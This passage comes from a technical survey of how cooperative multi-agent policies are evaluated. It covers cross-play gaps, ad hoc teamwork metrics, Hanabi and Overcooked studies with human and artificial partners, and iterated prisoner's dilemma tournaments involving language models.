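Language models can have a gap without any training on the game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) described several small games to language models in words and told them they would play with independently developed partners. They asked the models to choose moves or to write a program that plays both roles, and treated each program as the equivalent of a training run.

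In their version of the guessing game, showing the pet takes 5 points off the score, so a careful pair can always earn 5. Pairs of different models usually scored well below this. In one game, the output of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stated that there was no real reason to prefer either meaning of the light, but the model still used "on" for a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as the guesser, treated a dog as the natural meaning.

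Some smaller models did better. Qwen3-14B nearly always paid to show the pet, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on regardless of the pet. But Qwen3-14B paid less often when the experimenters replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights, and less often still when they translated the game into German, so its good result depended partly on the wording. GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time, but only 5% when the prompt told it that its partner was an identical copy. It seems to have relied on the copy following the same convention, although it had no consistent convention.

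The programs also had a clear gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. Many relied on alphabetical order but applied it differently. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but some programs sorted the signals differently. The order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. In another game, however, every program independently matched letters to numbers in order, and their cross-play was almost perfect. Other-Play and similar methods ignore names, so they would have produced safer policies with lower scores.

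Hayler and colleagues improved results by adding a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. Independent developers could agree to share such an instruction. With it, the models that chose their own moves consistently paid to show the pet. But the same instruction made them keep taking the safe option even in games with enough rounds to establish a convention. At least part of their improvement in the guessing game therefore came from caution.

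When some language models play together, differences in skill can matter more than differences in conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent, which averaged 14.9 in Hanabi self-play, into teams of o4-mini agents, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages. This is preliminary evidence from a single pair of models, and neither played well enough for a clash of advanced conventions to lower the score much.

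### Partners from other code and other methods

Runs that differ only in their random seed are very similar partners. In practice, separate teams would write their own code, so Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences in implementation matter. They created 22 implementations of Other-Play that varied in details such as the network design, the size of the randomness bonus and the learning rate schedule. They trained eight policies with each, 176 in total, on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

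The team discarded the 11 implementations with a self-play score below 5. Among the other 11, cross-play averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the study could have missed a small difference but not a large one.

This is encouraging for the usual practice of varying only the seed, but the study covers one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. The same team also made all the variations, and independent teams might interpret the method differently or disagree about a game's symmetries. Forkel and colleagues found a similar tolerance in Hanabi, where policies trained with different randomness bonuses were almost perfectly compatible, but only if the bonuses were high and close together.

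Partners trained by a different method are a harder test. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, credit this extension to *Any-Play*, a 2022 paper by Lucas and Allen. Take a run $a$ of one method and a run $b$ of the other. The score averages both ways of assigning the roles, over many such pairs of runs:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[M_{ab} + M_{ba}\big]$$

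Lucas and Allen also proposed a one-sided score, in which the partners come from methods that aren't designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Hui and colleagues used it to test six methods in two-player Hanabi, with 40 partners from four kinds of self-play. TrajeDi, MEP and their own method, ScaPT, train an agent with a varied population of partners.

| Method | Partners from the same method | 40 self-play partners |
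|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning has the best score when paired with agents trained by the same method and the worst with the self-play partners. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. That is a little harsh, since zero-shot coordination lets both sides agree on a method in advance, and Off-Belief Learning does this very well. But it is not general in any broader sense. The choice of partners doesn't fully explain its low score, because Other-Play and the population methods scored at least 13 with the same 40 partners. Off-Belief Learning probably does worse because an agent trained to ignore private codes can't follow partners who use them.

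The one-sided score is also biased by the choice of partners in the pool. Hui and colleagues found that some of the 40 partners were easy for most agents to work with and others were difficult for nearly all of them, so a different selection could change the averages considerably. The three population methods have standard errors of about 3 points on this score, so the table doesn't show which of them is best. Researchers can use people or purpose-built teammates instead of self-play agents, though these tests need more preparation.

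### How a small gap can mislead

Kirk and colleagues' warning against judging by a gap alone applies here too, because policies that have learned very little can have no gap. If every Anna in the guessing game ends it immediately, every entry in the matrix is 1. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues found that the gap closed only when the randomness bonus was too high for the policies to learn effectively. Fictitious co-play has the smallest gap in all four new Overcooked kitchens above, but in Demo Cook it scores only 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. Testers therefore need to report the cross-play score as well as the gap. Wolski and colleagues' minimum self-play score also helps to exclude policies that have learned very little, but it limits their result to implementations that worked.

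The average can hide what happens in individual pairings. In the three-run example, the cross-play score is −3.3, but every pair scores either 10 or −10. In real matrices, *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) found clusters of agents that cooperated almost perfectly with each other and scored close to zero with everyone else. In Counter Circuit, ordinary agents averaged 59 in cross-play with a standard deviation of 57, because some pairs did as well as in self-play and others failed completely. An experiment with only three or four runs could easily miss a cluster.

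Ni and colleagues make use of these clusters. They measure how similar runs $i$ and $j$ are by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} + M_{ji}}{M_{ii} + M_{jj}}$$

In the three-run example, the similarity is 1 between runs 1 and 2 and −1 between runs 1 and 3. The researchers group similar partners and train a specialist policy for each group. During play, the agent infers what its new partner intends to do and chooses a specialist accordingly. In Overcooked, this worked better than one policy trained for all partners.

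A large matrix also contains less evidence than its size suggests. Eight runs give 56 cross-play entries, but each run appears in 14 of them. In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, three of the eight policies were noticeably weak, and 36 of the 56 entries include at least one of them. Testers who treat the entries as independent will usually underestimate the margin of error. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each run in only one pairing within an implementation when they estimate the error. Forkel and colleagues describe the same correction but do not use it for their main Hanabi scores, which come from four or five runs each. The margins they report for those scores may therefore be too narrow.

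Separate runs may agree because they share a starting point. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained simulated cars to imitate drivers in one city, then adapted them to another by self-play. When they paired policies from five seeds, cars did about as well with cars from other runs as with copies of themselves. In one version adapted from Boston to Singapore, they reached their goals 94.3% of the time in both cases. The team attributes this to the imitation policy, because every run started from it and was penalized for straying from it.

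They also placed each policy among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. The policies still did much better than the original imitation policy, but reached their goals less often than in self-play. The team suggests that the policies had learned to expect other cars to respond to them, for example when merging or giving way. Cross-play could not reveal this habit because the policies from every run shared it. However, the replayed cars could not react, so the policies may do better among real drivers than they did in this test.

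## Tests with unfamiliar teammates, artificial and human

In cross-play, every partner comes from the same training method, so the test can miss a habit that all the runs share. Tests of ad hoc teamwork avoid this problem because the tester chooses the teammates. A teammate may follow a hand-written script, come from a different training method, imitate recorded human play or be a person. The agent under test can't control its teammate or agree on anything with it beforehand. Testers usually assume the teammate is competent and at least roughly shares the agent's goal.

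An agent's score with unfamiliar teammates depends on which teammates the tester picks. In a cooking game, for example, a good agent will score low if its teammate can't cook, and a poor agent may score high if its teammate does all the work.

### Return, worst case and regret

Let $J(\pi, \tau)$ be the average return, or total reward per game, that policy $\pi$ earns with teammate $\tau$. Let $J^*(\tau)$ be the most that any policy could earn with that teammate. With $N$ teammates, testers can summarise the results in three ways:

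$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau} J(\pi,\tau) \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{\tau} J(\pi,\tau) \qquad \text{largest regret} = \max_{\tau}\big[J^*(\tau) - J(\pi,\tau)\big]$$

The quantity in square brackets is the best-response regret with a single teammate.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each pick up one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they pick different ones. Suppose success is worth 1 point, Beth always takes the first object and Carl always takes the second. Anna doesn't know which of them she is playing with.

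| Anna's policy | With Beth | With Carl | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take the second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same for these policies, and no policy has zero regret with both teammates. But if Anna plays ten rounds with the same teammate and can see what the teammate took, she can guess in the first round and choose correctly in the other nine. She then earns 9.5 points out of 10 on average with either teammate. In longer games, a test of ad hoc teamwork therefore also measures how quickly an agent works out what its teammate is doing.

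Another teammate, Dan, never picks anything up. He reduces every policy's worst case to 0 but adds nothing to its regret, because no policy could score higher with him. Villin and colleagues train an agent while an adversary adjusts how often each teammate appears. An adversary that minimises return would always choose Dan, and the agent would learn nothing, whereas one that maximises regret would not choose him.

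The summaries can disagree in practice. Villin and colleagues trained cooking agents in several ways and tested them in two kitchens with teammates from a separate population. Agents that trained with their own past versions averaged 152 points, and agents that trained with an even mixture of teammates averaged 151, but with the hardest teammate their scores were 17 and 34. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversary did better on both measures, scoring 196 on average and 66 in the worst case. Their maximum regret was 266 (standard error 10), slightly higher than the 248 (standard error 28) of agents trained against the regret-maximising adversary, but the errors are too large to rank the two.

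Villin and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a policy's return can change when a new teammate resembles a familiar one. Suppose the two teammates' action probabilities differ by less than $\epsilon$ in total in every situation, the game lasts $H$ steps, and no single reward is larger than $r$. Then

$$|J(\pi,\tau) - J(\pi,\tau')| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon H^2 r$$

The guarantee is weak for long games. If a game has 100 steps and no negative rewards, the returns can't differ by more than $100r$ anyway, so the formula adds information only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.02, which means the new teammate shifts less than one percentage point of probability from some actions to others. For less similar teammates, testers have to rely on experiments.

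### Allowing for the teammate's ability

Suppose the best possible partner could earn 10 points with Beth, a beginner, and 200 with Carl, an expert. Anna earns 10 with Beth and 100 with Carl, averaging 55. Another agent earns 0 and 120, averaging 60. The second agent has the higher raw average, although it failed completely with Beth. If we divide each return by the best achievable one, Anna scores 100% and 50%, and the other agent 0% and 60%. Anna then averages 75%, and the other agent 30%.

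Subtracting the best achievable return, $J^*(\tau)$, instead of dividing by it would rank policies in the same order as average return does. Wang and colleagues point out that $J^*(\tau)$ doesn't depend on the agent, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret. Division changes the ranking because it gives every teammate the same weight, regardless of how many points a team with that teammate can score.

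*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, reports this normalised return. It includes ready-made teammates for Overcooked, Hanabi and level-based foraging, a grid world in which agents collect food together. They come from three sources:

- Scripts written by hand. One forager always goes for the nearest food, for example, and another approaches a piece of food only once its teammate is standing next to it. One cook specialises in onions and another in plates. The eight Hanabi scripts range from a cautious player to one that takes desperate risks when the deck runs out.
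- Reinforcement learning, using four methods that produce different kinds of partner.
- Records of human play. For foraging, the researchers collected 1,299 games from 180 people, then trained an agent to play well while staying close to what these people did. The Overcooked teammates imitate an older set of human games.

To estimate the best achievable return with each teammate, the researchers train a separate PPO agent with each one for 10 million steps. They then pair every agent with every teammate and keep the highest return any agent earned with that teammate. For some foraging scripts, they could program a perfect partner, so they didn't need an estimate.

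The same pairings form a matrix with a row for each teammate and a column for each best response. In the game with two objects, the best response to Beth scores 1 with her and 0 with Carl, and the best response to Carl does the reverse. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere mean that each teammate needs a different response. If one response does well with every teammate, the teammates are less varied than they look. In *JaxAHT*, scores are generally highest on the diagonal, but some blocks off the diagonal are also high, especially among teammates trained by the same method.

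The matrix can also exaggerate how varied the teammates are. Two teammates that behave almost identically may seem to need different responses because each trained response is so brittle that a tiny change makes it fail. The researchers therefore trained a network to recognise each pair from a recording of its play. Most pairs were clearly distinct in the two tasks they checked, a kitchen and a foraging grid.

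Like an exploiter's winnings, the estimate of $J^*(\tau)$ is only a lower bound, so the agent's normalised return can look too high. *JaxAHT* found clear examples in which agents trained with many teammates earned more with a particular teammate than the PPO agent trained only with that teammate. The researchers think broad experience helped these agents with partners who are hard to learn from when training only with them. They raised the estimates accordingly before comparing methods.

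That comparison covered five tasks. The researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test. No method was best everywhere. Fictitious co-play, one of the oldest and simplest methods, was among the three strongest, and the researchers suspect that earlier comparisons controlled less carefully for computing power. Adding a component that explicitly models the teammate helped in Overcooked, where partners take on different roles, but it made little difference in foraging and clearly hurt performance in a small version of Hanabi.

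### Learning about a teammate during play

Anna's improvement over ten rounds is an example of adaptation without further training. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can sometimes adapt this way by taking the history of play as input. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such networks could adapt to unfamiliar cooks. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains on records of other agents improving with a teammate, in the hope that the network will learn to improve in the same way. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of earlier play.

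The networks trained on about 150 million steps of play with 80 teammates, all trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates were scripted cooks from four families, ranging from those that contribute very little on their own to those that do whatever seems most useful. The researchers ran 100 games with each teammate and compared the networks with a random agent. The table averages the scores for each family over six familiar kitchens, and the last row uses two new ones.

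| Teammates | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute little on their own | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Work only in one area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Follow a fixed sequence | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Do what seems most useful | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All four families | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| All four families, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

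On average, the networks did about as well as random play in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. A third method, which trains the network to maximise return directly, scored 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones.

These are raw returns, and in the familiar kitchens they depend far more on the teammate than on the agent. Switching from the least to the most capable family of teammates adds around 30 points, while switching agents with the same teammate family changes the score by less than 3. In four of the six kitchens, the most capable teammates earned at least 35 points even with the random agent, and 40 with either network. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether the networks can cooperate. Without an estimate of the best achievable return, it is also hard to tell whether a score of zero with the least capable teammates is a failure.

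The two remaining kitchens are more informative. In one, Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9, while the random agent scored 0. The game penalises wrong deliveries, and the random agent presumably avoided penalties because it finished too few dishes to deliver a wrong one. In the other kitchen, the two networks scored higher than the random agent, with 5.5 and 9.1 compared with 0.2.

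In almost every pairing, returns hardly rose over the 100 games, which is the strongest evidence against adaptation. A network whose return is already 40 may have no room to improve, but this can't explain the flat results in the two harder kitchens. Jing and colleagues also tried larger networks, histories of up to 10,000 steps, and showing the network its teammate's actions. Some of these changes helped a little in particular kitchens, but none produced steady improvement during play.

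### Teammates that sabotage strangers

Scripting teammates by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate varied ones automatically. One popular approach trains a population of pairs to score well within each pair and badly when partners are swapped between pairs. Training for low cross-play scores is supposed to push the pairs towards different ways of working.

A pair can get a low cross-play score more easily by using its first few moves as a secret handshake and playing as badly as possible with anyone who doesn't complete it. In Hanabi, a player can deliberately play the wrong cards until the third mistake ends the game. An agent learns little from such a teammate, because the return is low whatever the agent does after missing the handshake. Best-response regret filters out Dan but not these teammates, because their own partners know the handshake and score well with them.

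Wang and colleagues study the problem with a five-round game. In each round, both players choose heads, tails or sabotage. They earn 1 point if they both choose heads or both choose tails, and 0 if one chooses heads and the other tails. If either chooses sabotage, they lose 1 point and the game ends. Suppose Beth's partner always matches her, for a total of 5 points, while Anna always plays the opposite. If Beth keeps playing normally, Anna earns 0 and her regret is 5. If Beth sabotages the game after the first mismatch, Anna ends on −1 and her regret is 6. A training method that rewards Beth for Anna's regret therefore rewards this sabotage, which doesn't affect Beth's score with her own partner.

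An obvious remedy is to reward the teammate for competence as well. Let the teammate maximise the agent's regret plus $\lambda$ times what the teammate can earn with its best response. Wang and colleagues prove that the teammate and its best response will then earn at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the most that any teammate could earn with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the least that any teammate could earn with the current agent. If these are 100 and 0, a weight of 1 guarantees 50 points and a weight of 3 guarantees 75.

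Beth would still pass this test, because she plays perfectly with the right partner. The guarantee only covers games that the best response plays from the beginning. Wang and colleagues compare this to a robot chef that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A partner who knows to keep clear never triggers the stop, so the robot looks competent, but once a stranger has triggered it, even the best partner could not finish a dish.

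Their training method, ROTATE, therefore checks competence in the middle of a game too. It repeats the following steps:

1. Freeze the agent, and train a new teammate together with that teammate's best response.
2. Let the agent and the teammate play for a while, then have the best response take over from the agent. The teammate earns its competence bonus only if the best response can still do well from there.
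3. Add the teammate to a growing collection, and train the agent with members drawn at random.

The sabotage game has 341 situations in which a player has to choose an action. Teammates trained only to maximise regret over whole games chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of these situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

Wang and colleagues then compared ROTATE with six other methods in level-based foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates for each task. ROTATE had the highest normalised return in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. The best method in that kitchen trains the agent with teammates who minimise its return. The same method came last in foraging and in the Forced Coordination kitchen, which both require cooperation. Training with hostile teammates had probably taught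 the agent to manage without help, a defensive skill that can pass for good teamwork only in tasks that don't require cooperation.

Very cooperative training partners weren't always best either. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents did best with unfamiliar teammates when the competence bonus was moderate, but in foraging, larger bonuses kept helping. ROTATE's advantage was less clear in the *JaxAHT* comparison, where it shared the lead with fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, a method that also trains teammates to stay cooperative after a mismatch. The corresponding author of *JaxAHT* is the first author of the ROTATE paper, so this weaker result doesn't come from a rival team.

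### Hanabi with people

The most direct way to find out whether an agent can work with people is to let people play with it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, recruited 56 testers of all levels through Reddit, Discord, social media and a board-game forum. Each tester played one game of two-player Hanabi with each of three partners, in random order. One partner was a human expert with over 500 hours of experience. The other two were agents:

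- BR-BC is a best response to a network that imitates human moves.
- piKL3 uses a stronger model of human players at several levels of skill. Its training discourages moves that people would be unlikely to make, and it searches ahead during the game to avoid serious mistakes.

All players had random usernames and couldn't chat, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents. The table shows the average score out of 25, with standard errors.

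| Testers | Number | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers | 2 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate players | 23 | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Human experts did very well with each other and poorly with beginners. The beginners' lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain this, because the same beginners scored over 14 with the agents. Hu and colleagues note that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and that many advanced players mostly play with people they know. The experts may therefore have adapted to one another, as policies trained by self-play do.

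Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts overall. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if we treat the games as independent. The comparison between the two agents is less certain. Individual scores have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, in part because losing all three lives gives a score of 0. With 56 games per partner, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take roughly 1,400 games with each agent.

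A second experiment reduced this variation by recruiting only experts, who played up to 20 games each and alternated between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. piKL3 averaged 22.23 points over 113 games and BR-BC averaged 21.21 over 111. piKL3 achieved perfect scores in 32% of its games and BR-BC in 23%. Neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.097 for scores and 0.058 for perfect games). The experts also had time to get used to each agent, so this test differs from one with unfamiliar teammates.

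### Models of human players

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces people with models of them, called human proxies, because human games are expensive and hard to repeat. Training started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live. Networks learned to imitate the players, then improved through self-play with a penalty for straying from the imitation.

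The second step was necessary because pure imitation breaks down in unfamiliar positions. The three-player imitation networks scored 0 in 66% and 76% of their games, while the finished proxies did so in less than 0.4%. The second step also made the proxies slightly less like the players they imitate. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves correctly, compared with 66% and 71% for the corresponding imitation networks. When a hint was available, the proxies gave one 45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

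Entrants receive 3,079 human games for training, 1,858 of them with two players. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server. Entrants must register and get only one evaluation, of 1,000 games, so they can't tune an agent to these particular partners. The table shows the first two-player results.

| Agent | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| BR-BC, trained on the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
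| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation improved by self-play, released games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the human conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-Belief Learning came first without using any human data, but in the earlier experiment by Hui and colleagues it came last of six methods with partners trained by self-play. The versions and training details may differ, but the reversal is so large that the choice of teammates must explain most of it. Human hints may stay closer to their literal meaning than the private codes that arise in self-play, and an agent that ignores such codes would then lose less with human partners. A ranking of agents by ad hoc teamwork is therefore hard to interpret without a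 description of the teammates.

Other-Play had a median score of 19 but an average below 14, so it often cooperated well but sometimes failed completely. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, played only 100 games, and its result is weak evidence about current models. More human data would help BR-BC, which scored 22.59 when trained on the entire collection.

Human proxies can respond to unexpected moves within a game, but unlike real people, they don't learn from one game to the next, get confused by the interface or lose patience with a partner. They also represent only one community, because all the games in the collection follow a family of conventions popular on hanab.live. The released two-player games average 23.4 points, with none below 13, while the games that Hu and colleagues used for training came from a more casual website and averaged 15.9. An agent that does well with the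 proxies may still struggle with the beginners in the earlier study.

The checks on the proxies mostly compare them with data from the same website. A model could predict individual moves well and still not react to a strange partner as a person would, because the recorded games contain few such partners. The researchers behind the challenge accept that only games between people and the proxies can settle whether this happens, and they leave those games for future work.

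### Scores and trust in Overcooked

People can also judge a partner in ways that a score doesn't capture. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested an agent called TALENTS with 119 people recruited online. The agent learns from recordings of artificial cooks, which it groups by similar strategy. During a game, it predicts what a partner from each group would do next and gives more weight to the groups whose predictions are correct. The weights never become fixed, so the agent can adjust if the partner changes strategy.

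Each participant played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different agent each time. One comparison agent, GAMMA, trained with a wide range of artificially generated partners. The other was a best response to a fixed population. The experimenters slowed all the agents to human speed. After each round, participants rated their workload, their trust in the agent, their satisfaction, the agent's coordination and how smoothly the team worked.

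TALENTS teams scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p = 0.003 for the overall effect of the agent). Participants also rated TALENTS above the best-response agent for smooth teamwork (p = 0.02 overall) and trust (p = 0.04 overall). The score result is fairly strong, partly because every participant played with all three agents, which removes differences in skill between people. The ratings are weaker evidence because there were five questionnaires, and a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which neither rating meets. The researchers also excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 participants remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

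An overall result can hide differences between kitchens. In tests with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, one version of TALENTS averaged 842 points in an open kitchen, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for the best-response agent. In Forced Coordination, where each cook depends on the other, TALENTS averaged 57 points, below the best-response agent's 79. The researchers attribute the lower score to training with many ineffective partners, which gave TALENTS too few rewards to learn the task well.

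## Social dilemmas, where the safest policy may not cooperate

In a social dilemma, a policy that never cooperates is very hard to exploit, but it may earn very little. It can therefore score well on exploitability and poorly on reward.

### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna and Beth each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

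Suppose the players know in advance that they will play ten rounds. Each could always defect, always cooperate, or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

Always-defect is a best response to itself, so two copies of it have a NashConv of 0. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 32 points instead of 30, so each player could gain 2 and NashConv is 4. The best response to always-cooperate is to defect every time, which earns 50 instead of 30, so NashConv is 40. All three policies do worst against an opponent who always defects. Against that opponent, tit-for-tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine.

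| Policy | Self-play score per player | NashConv | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 40 | 0 |

Always-defect ranks first on both worst-case measures, although two copies of it earn only a third as much as two copies of tit-for-tat. Exploitability favors caution here, even when caution greatly reduces the payoff.

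Tit-for-tat has a positive NashConv only because the players know which round is the last. Suppose instead that the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it still lasts ten rounds on average. Two copies of tit-for-tat still average 30 points each, but neither can plan to defect in the last round, and their NashConv is 0. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself whenever the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Always-defect still has a NashConv of 0, so NashConv is the same for an equilibrium worth 30 points per player and one worth 10.

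How we interpret an experiment therefore depends heavily on the chance of ending. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies with ending chances of 10%, 25% and 75%. With the payoffs above, mutual tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium at 10% and 25% but not at 75%.

Averaging over several partners has a different problem. The next table returns to exactly ten rounds and pairs each policy with all three policies, including a copy of itself. The last column shows what each policy's partners earn.

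| Policy | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | With always-cooperate | Average | Partners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20.0 | 36.7 |

Always-defect has the best average because it scores 50 points against the unconditional cooperator. If we replace that cooperator in the pool with a second tit-for-tat player, always-defect's average drops to 12.7 and it comes last, while tit-for-tat still averages 23 and always-cooperate 20.

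Testers therefore also need to report what the partners earned. In the original pool, always-defect is less than 2 points ahead of tit-for-tat, but its partners earn about 18 points less than tit-for-tat's. The partners' average isn't enough by itself either. Always-cooperate has the highest partner average, partly because a defector earns 50 points against it.

Best-response regret can also favor always-defect over tit-for-tat, because it counts failing to exploit a cooperator as a mistake. Tit-for-tat earns 30 points with an unconditional cooperator and could have earned 50, so its largest regret is 20, compared with 18 for always-defect. Without the cooperator in the pool, tit-for-tat's largest regret falls to 2, while always-defect's stays at 18.

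### Winning matches and winning tournaments

Always-defect never scores less than its opponent in a match, even in the pool where it has the lowest average. It beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9 and always-cooperate by 50 to 0.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) calls a strategy a "rival" if its long-run average payoff never falls below the other player's. A "partner" strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself and ensures that anyone who defects against it gets less than they would have from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat is both, as long as nobody makes mistakes. But a single accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players.

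Murase and Baek searched for strategies that are both partners and rivals even when players occasionally make mistakes. They found about 7 trillion among the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies that remember three rounds. One of these, CAPRI, punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, and it accepts punishment for its own mistakes. A strategy can therefore cooperate in this game and still be protected against exploitation, but it needs a longer memory than tit-for-tat has.

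Even the most famous result in this field depends on the pool of opponents. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the 63 programs from the second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

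Knight and colleagues then added 209 newer strategies. Borufsen's program, the best of the originals, came 16th, so tit-for-tat finished lower. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer, and these strategies seemed to gain by exploiting weaker players. Knight and colleagues point out that the original field was unusually cooperative, with a cooperation rate of 75%. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

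Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a similar tournament against 240 classic strategies. The payoffs were the same as Anna and Beth's. Each match either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The paper concludes that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies and shared the habits of good cooperators, such as retaliating against defection but forgiving it.

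The paper mainly reports wins and score differences over time, which are poor measures for this game. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, and always-defect can never be outscored. A ranking by wins would therefore favour always-defect even in a pool where it earns the fewest points.

In a more useful part of the study, the opponent changed strategy in the middle of a match. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Such a test can show whether a policy responds to what its partner is doing now or to how the partner played at the start.

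The comparison with people is much weaker. It had only ten human participants, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they adapted faster than the models. Its results table lists 5.4 rounds to adapt for people and 3.7 for the best model, but the introduction describes the models as slower. The table also lists the model as cooperating in 81% of its moves against a fixed opponent and earning 4.25 points, presumably per round. If both figures cover the same rounds, they can't both be right, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.4 points.

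### Training language models in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to play three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. The prompt called the moves A and B so that the models couldn't simply recognise the game.
- Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Both know what each item is worth to each player, but they can't talk.
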